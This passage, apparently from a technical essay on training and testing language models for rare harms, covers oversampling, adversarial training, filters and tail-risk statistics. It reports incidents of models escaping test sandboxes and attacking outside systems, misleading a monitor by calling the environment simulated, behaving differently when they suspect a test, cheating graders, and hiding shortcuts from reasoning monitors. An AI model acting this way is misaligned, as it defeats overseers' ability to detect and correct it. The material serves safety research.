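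The correction keeps the expected gradient the same and reduces its noise, so a low-priority harm stays low-priority. Also multiplying by a severity of 100 gives each oversampled harmful response a weight of 0.1. Omitting the correction in effect multiplies every reward and penalty on these prompts by 1,000, including any reward for refusing. It seems better to choose the sampling rate and the severity separately, because the sampling rate controls noise while the severity should depend on how bad the harm is.

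Ziegler and colleagues repeated harmful examples up to five times when training a safety classifier. This seemed to help in a preliminary test, but the effect wasn't statistically significant. Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures can itself be dangerous. This is a practical concern because, in Anthropic's incidents, models did real damage during exercises that were supposed to be isolated.

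### Searching for the inputs that trigger harm

Oversampling requires the developer to know which prompts to repeat. In adversarial training, people or programs look for inputs that make a model fail, and the developer trains the model on those inputs. Ziegler and colleagues tested this on a classifier that filtered the output of a story-writing model. The story-writing model had to add one sentence to a story without injuring any character, and the classifier had to reject sentences that broke this rule.

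The researchers started with 166,210 labeled examples. Contractors then wrote injurious sentences that the classifier missed, and GPT-3 paraphrased them. Finally, a tool highlighted the words that most affected the classifier's score and suggested substitutes to help the contractors find more failures. The researchers retrained the classifier after each round and kept the total number of examples constant.

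After all three rounds, contractors could still find new failures, but it took them longer. They needed 26 minutes on average with the tool, up from 13 for the original classifier, and 44 minutes without it, up from 20. The failures they found were also less blatant. But on ordinary test examples, the original and final classifiers each missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences, so a developer who looked only at that score would have seen no improvement.

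Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives several reasons why this kind of search can miss catastrophic behavior. Users may try things the testers didn't think of, or spend more effort on attacks than the testers did. A model might also behave well whenever it detects signs that it is in training. More searching doesn't fully solve this, since a model that is good at recognizing tests could pass all of them.

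The center proposes training against rare harmful behavior without finding an input that triggers it. The testers would define a broad distribution of inputs, the developer would use the network's internal structure to estimate the probability of harm on that distribution, and training would lower the estimate. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) describes this as a generalization of adversarial training, which is the special case where the distribution contains only inputs that someone has found. But the approach needs accurate estimates for very rare events, and the center had not beaten methods based on oversampling when it wrote the proposal. The language-model experiments described in *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) used transformers with only one to four layers. The approach is still at the research stage, and developers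 cannot yet use it on large models.

### Hard limits outside the objective

A filter can block harmful responses regardless of their reward. Ziegler and colleagues' final classifier rejected any sentence with a score above 0.18%, far stricter than the 5% threshold they had used when looking for failures. It discarded about a quarter of harmless sentences, but the quality of the stories stayed almost the same. People preferred filtered stories to unfiltered ones 49.4% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality.

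The filter did little damage because a story can continue in many ways, so the model could write a different sentence. A filter that rejected a quarter of harmless answers to coding questions would do more damage, especially if it rejected every good answer to some questions. A fallback can help in that case, as long as training doesn't reward it so much that the model gives up on difficult requests.

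Anthropic checked whether its existing safeguards would have stopped the three incidents it studied in depth. The classifiers that screen for hacking in one of its public models would have blocked all three, but Anthropic doesn't use them in security exercises because they flag so much of the legitimate work there. A second safeguard, which reviews each action before a coding agent carries it out, would have denied 66% of the actions in the Mythos 5 incident, 55% in another, and only 7% in the third.

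A monitor that reviewed transcripts afterward would have flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's written reasoning misled the monitor by describing the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. A monitor that relies on the model's account of what is happening can therefore make the same mistake as the model. Isolating the exercises from the internet, as Anthropic had intended, would have prevented the incidents without any need to judge individual actions.

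### Learning from more common failures

Training against common misbehavior may also reduce rarer and more serious kinds, although the same process can make misbehavior worse. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces part of this behavior to training. During one training run, agents increasingly searched for hidden files, inspected network settings and tested the limits of their tools. Training reinforced this behavior, and OpenAI thinks that may have made the model more likely to use similar techniques later. Agents also left messages for one another, rarely at first, through channels they weren't supposed to use.

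A severity weight can't help if the grader counts the harmful behavior as success, and rules that favor hard tasks can make the problem worse. Suppose the model can't solve a task honestly, and one of 16 rollouts gets the reward by cheating. Once the average reward is subtracted, that rollout counts +0.94 under the mean rule, +3.9 under GRPO and +15 under the practical version of the log rule in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*. If the grader catches one harmful response and the other 15 succeed, the harmful response counts −0.94, −3.9 and −1 under the same three rules. The log rule can therefore reinforce a rare undetected cheat 15 times as strongly as it discourages a rare detected harm.

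Impossible tasks were a large part of the OpenAI incident. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the security test, and these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on their improvised message board. Although this happened in a test rather than a training run, training collections can also contain impossible tasks. This is another reason to check the hardest tasks by hand before giving them extra weight.

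During training, Anthropic found behavior similar to that in its own incidents, but milder. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model did something reckless or dishonest and justified it by saying that the environment was simulated. At that rate, a run of 4 million responses would contain about 1,000 examples, enough to learn from. Most of the cases Anthropic found came from a group of computer-use tasks whose intended solutions weren't available. Anthropic has fixed or removed many of these tasks.

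It also deliberately makes some tasks impossible and rewards the model only for accepting that it can't finish. To test the effect, it continued training from a checkpoint partway through Mythos 5's training, using more of these and other alignment tasks. It then measured how far the model distorted the evidence to justify harmful actions, on a scale from 1 to 10 where 1 is best. The average score was 5.2 at the checkpoint, 2.8 after training on the extra tasks and 4.1 for the released Mythos 5. The test used simulated scenarios and a model grader. It is also unclear how closely the mild cases in training are related to the severe ones, because in some other models the two didn't rise and fall together.

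Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 with a few early alignment tasks of this kind, and another without them but with a new penalty for asking unnecessary questions. The second version did slightly worse on alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between runs, and employees found it much more usable. Anthropic released the second version and now considers leaving out the alignment tasks a mistake.

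## Testing a trained model for the failures its objective neglects

A good score on the training objective reveals little about failures that the objective barely counts. Policy A had the highest mean of the three original policies but failed nine in ten people in a crisis. A developer therefore has to measure these failures separately, starting with success on each unit.

### Reporting every unit

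A useful report lists each unit's success rate and its change from a baseline, usually the model before training, along with the mean, the minimum, and a low quantile of the success rates, such as the tenth percentile. *Multi-Task GRPO* compares methods by both worst-task and average performance, while many papers report less. The quantile helps show whether the worst unit is an isolated failure or one of several weak ones.

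Each task's change from the baseline is easy to leave out, but it can show damage that the other numbers don't. Suppose training raises success on 19 tasks from 0.70 to 0.74 and lowers it on a twentieth from 0.95 to 0.75. The average and the lowest success rate both rise, even though success on the twentieth task fell by 0.20.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.71 | 0.74 |
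| Tenth percentile | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| Largest drop on one task | – | 0.20 |

The first three numbers all improve, yet people who use the model for the twentieth task now see five times as many failures.

It also helps to split the results by categories that weren't used in training, such as language or conversation length, because the success rate for each task or user is itself an average and can hide failures. The tests should cover whatever was sacrificed to improve the objective. For example, a model trained for pass@16 should be tested on single attempts, and a model trained to avoid harm should be tested on harmless requests that it might refuse.

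### Why the lowest score misleads

If a model's true success rate is 0.70 on each of 20 tasks, and the developer tests it on 200 items per task, the scores will differ by chance. The standard error of each score is √(0.70 × 0.30/200) = 0.032. The lowest of 20 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.87 standard errors below the center, so the expected lowest score is 0.70 − 1.87 × 0.032 = 0.64.

| Test items per task | Standard error | Expected lowest of 20 scores |
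|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.065 | 0.58 |
| 200 | 0.032 | 0.64 |
| 2,000 | 0.010 | 0.68 |

Changes from a baseline have the same problem. If the developer tests the old and new models on separate sets of 200 items per task, and their true performance is the same on every task, the largest apparent drop among the 20 tasks averages about 0.09. Using the same items for both models reduces this noise.

One remedy is to find the worst task with one set of items and measure it with another. In the example, the selected task would average 0.70 on the new items, which is correct. But this method can overestimate the lowest success rate. Suppose one task has a success rate of 0.60 and the other 19 are at 0.70. With 200 items per task, the weak task gets the lowest score only about 85% of the time. The score on new items then averages about 0.62, because the developer sometimes measures one of the stronger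 tasks instead.

On average, the true minimum lies between the two numbers. The measured score of the truly worst task is right on average, and the lowest measured score can't be higher than that score, so it tends to underestimate the minimum. The task the developer selects has a true success rate at least as high as the minimum, so its score on new items tends to overestimate the minimum. If the two numbers are far apart, the developer should test the weakest few tasks on more items before changing the training.

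### Choosing a checkpoint by its minimum

Developers usually save many checkpoints during training and release the one that scores best. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true success rate of 0.70 on each of 20 tasks, and the developer ranks them by their lowest measured task score. If the noise is independent, the highest of these 20 lowest scores averages about 0.67. The developer would report a gain of 0.03 over a typical checkpoint, although all the checkpoints are equally good.

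Noise can also lead a developer to choose the worse checkpoint. If one checkpoint has a true success rate of 0.72 on every task and another has 0.70, choosing by the minimum task score picks the worse one about 19% of the time. Choosing by the mean does so only about 2% of the time, because the mean uses all 4,000 test items and the minimum depends mostly on the 200 items of one task. When two checkpoints have close minimums, it seems sensible to choose by the mean. Under any rule, the developer should report the chosen checkpoint's scores on items not used to choose it.

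### What a test without failures can show

A test for a rare harm usually finds no instances of it. By the rule of three, if n independent responses contain no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n. This bound comes from setting (1 − e)^n, the probability of no harm in n responses when the harm rate is e, to 5% and solving for e, using the fact that log 0.05 is about −3.

If a model gives 3,000 responses and none are harmful, we can conclude only that its harm rate is probably below one in 1,000. Lowering that bound to one in a million takes 3 million responses without a failure, which is close to the size of the training run in the previous section.

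The bound applies to the mix of prompts that the developer tested. If each of 20 tasks has no failures in 200 responses, the bound on the average failure rate is 3/4,000, or 0.075%, but the bound for any one task is 1.5%. If the grader detects only half of the harmful responses, the bound doubles to 6/n.

Repeated testing weakens the conclusion further. Suppose a developer tests 14 checkpoints with n responses each, and every checkpoint has a true harm rate of 3/n. Each has a 5% chance of passing with no failures, so the chance that at least one passes is about 51%. Releasing that checkpoint because it passed would be a mistake.

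### One answer and many answers

Many safety tests sample a single answer to each harmful request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this misses by giving 313 harmful requests to five safety-trained models. Each model answered every request once by choosing the most probable next piece of text at each step, then 10,000 times by random sampling. Another model judged whether each answer was harmful. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

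| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of samples can also change which model looks safer. With few samples, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after 1,000 samples per request.

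The last column depends heavily on the judge. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests even if the model never gave any. If false alarms were equally likely for every request, the judge's rate on Olmo-3-7B's answers was at most about one in 50,000, because a higher rate would have produced more than the 17.9% observed. But the judge might make more mistakes on another model's answers.

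Sampling 10,000 answers per request takes a lot of compute, and the estimate is still imprecise when harm is rare. Ten harmful answers in 10,000 suggest a rate of 0.1%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.05% to 0.18%. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They sample from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then weight the answers to correct for this, as one would for oversampled prompts. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's parameters, so outside testers can't use it on most commercial models.

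They also had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. This often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the probability for one request rose from about one in a million to 19% with its most harmful rewording. A low probability for one wording is therefore weak evidence about the request in general, and a test set should include several wordings of each request.

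### Forecasting the worst prompt

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses a small test to forecast how dangerous the worst prompt after release will be. The method relies on extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums and minimums.

One method first estimates, for each test prompt, the probability p that the model's response shows a harmful behavior. This probability can be positive even if no sampled response was harmful. The method then converts p to the score −log(−log p), which rises with p. Under fairly general conditions, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls along a straight line once the score is high enough. The method fits this line to the ten highest scores and extends it to larger numbers of prompts.

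−log p for the worst prompt shrinks by the same factor each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. Suppose p is one in a million for the worst of 100 prompts and one in 10,000 for the worst of 1,000. With base-10 logs, −log p falls from 6 to 4, so the factor is two thirds. The forecast is then 2.67 for 10,000 prompts, a probability of 0.2%, and 1.78 for 100,000 prompts, a probability of 1.7%.

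Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 test prompts about dangerous chemical and biological substances to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been very far off. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is.

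Most of these experiments measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is easy to compute but misses every other way of giving the same information. Angell and colleagues' estimates don't depend on one specific text. They used the estimates for 30% of their reworded requests to predict the highest risks among the other 70%, and the predictions were good. But a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups, so this was easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

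Both forecasts assume that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum tried to reduce this weakness by training models to fail predictably.

### Replaying real conversations

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI argue that most safety tests cover too few situations, don't represent ordinary use and are easy to recognize as tests. They instead take conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and the old model's reply, and have the new model write a reply. The share of bad replies is a forecast of the rate after release, and the developer can later check that forecast against real traffic. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes this method as part of the company's safety review.

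In a study of GPT-5.4, OpenAI used simulated deployment to predict whether rates of different kinds of misbehavior would rise or fall. Among rates that changed by at least a factor of 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time, compared with about half for guessing, according to the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The method is therefore useful for noticing that a new model has become worse in some respect.

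Replaying old conversations is much less useful for finding very rare harm. *OpenAI’s Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026) puts the limit at one in 200,000 messages. By the rule of three, ruling out that rate takes about 600,000 replayed messages without a failure. At 100 million messages a day, a harm just below the limit would occur almost 500 times a day. Old conversations also can't show what people will ask a model to do once it has new abilities.

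In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) can measure rarer behavior because they generate the prompts themselves. Their method expresses one very small probability as a product of larger ones. It starts with random prompts, keeps those with the most extreme responses, creates variations whose responses are at least as extreme, and repeats. If each of five rounds keeps the top tenth, and 30% of the last group crosses the final threshold, the estimated probability is 0.1⁵ × 0.3, or three in a million.

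Eshra and colleagues applied this to responses that were far too long or repetitive, and could estimate the probabilities of such responses with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied substantially with how they generated the prompts, so they recommend using the estimates to compare models under identical conditions and warn against treating them as rates in real use. Developers who need those rates still depend on data like OpenAI's.

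### Scoring the estimates

To find out which of several methods estimates a rare probability most accurately, researchers can test them on small models for which they know the true probability. But the usual error measures work badly for such small numbers. If the true probability is one in a million, an estimate of zero has a squared error of only 10⁻¹², although it misses the risk entirely. Measures based on ratios or logarithms become infinite or undefined when the estimate is zero.

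*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes a loss for a true probability q and an estimate x:

loss = the integral from q to x of (t − q)(t + ε)^(−a) dt.

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite when x is zero, and a sets the relative penalties for estimates that are too low or too high. When ε is negligible, a = 0 gives half the squared error, so the penalty for an estimate ten times too high is 100 times the penalty for one ten times too low. The two penalties are equal at a = 1.5. At a = 2, the penalty for the low estimate is 4.8 times the penalty for the high one, which is more suitable for serious harm. The loss is also proper, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by reporting their honest estimate.

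In tests on transformers with one to four layers, the best method depended on the relative penalties for overestimates and underestimates. The paper's own method often did best when the two penalties were about equal, but an older method that tends to overestimate could do better when the penalty for underestimates was much larger. A developer should therefore decide how serious each kind of mistake is before comparing methods.

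### Setting a filter from human ratings

A developer can also use test results to choose the threshold for the conformal filter of Chen and colleagues, which discards responses that an automatic scorer rates as too harmful. People first rate the harm in several responses to each sample prompt. For each candidate threshold, the developer records the worst human rating among the responses to each prompt that would pass, using zero if none would. The developer then computes the CVaR of these ratings across prompts and adds a margin for sampling error. Finally, the developer picks the loosest threshold for which this total, and the total for every stricter threshold, stays within the chosen limit.

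The automatic scorer doesn't have to be accurate for this to work. If its scores are unrelated to human ratings, the threshold will have to be very strict and the model will refuse often, which reduces its usefulness more than its safety.

The guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of prompts, which is a serious weakness when harm is rare. If one prompt in 10,000 leads to a harmful response, a sample of 1,000 prompts will include no harmful responses about 90% of the time. If every other rating in such a sample is zero, the estimated CVaR and its margin are both zero, and every threshold passes. By the rule of three, the harm rate could still be as high as 0.3%. If each harmful response is rated 1 and the tail level is 0.1, the true CVaR could be as high as 0.03. This method is therefore better suited to common problems, such as rude replies, than to rare catastrophes.

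### Models that suspect a test

All of these methods assume that the model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. This assumption is becoming harder to defend. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases in an AISI test.

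A model may suspect that it is being tested without behaving differently. But in the worst case, a model that suspected a test in 96% of trials would cause harm only in the other 4%, so the test would show just 4% of its real harm rate. If n trials produced no failures, the upper bound on the real harm rate would then be 75/n instead of 3/n.

There is some evidence that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an Anthropic audit that used interpretability tools to read the model's internal states. The readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how large the effect was, or whether it made the model look safer or less safe, so nobody can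 correct the test results for it.

A model's belief that it is in a simulation is also a poor excuse for bad behavior in a test. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) studies an incident in which Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during one of AISI's security tests. In simulated versions of the test, the model often gave invalid arguments that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends counting such behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

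### Penalties that hide a failure

Training can also make a failure harder to detect without removing it. In a Google training run described in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally also applied to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A developer who counted only the open ones would have thought the penalty worked much better than it did. Google gives this as a reason for not penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning.

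A grader can find hidden shortcuts only by examining what the model did, for example by checking which files it changed or running its program on new tests. A model trained on any grader's reward may learn to avoid detection instead of avoiding the failure, so it is worth keeping at least one grader and one set of prompts out of both training and checkpoint selection.
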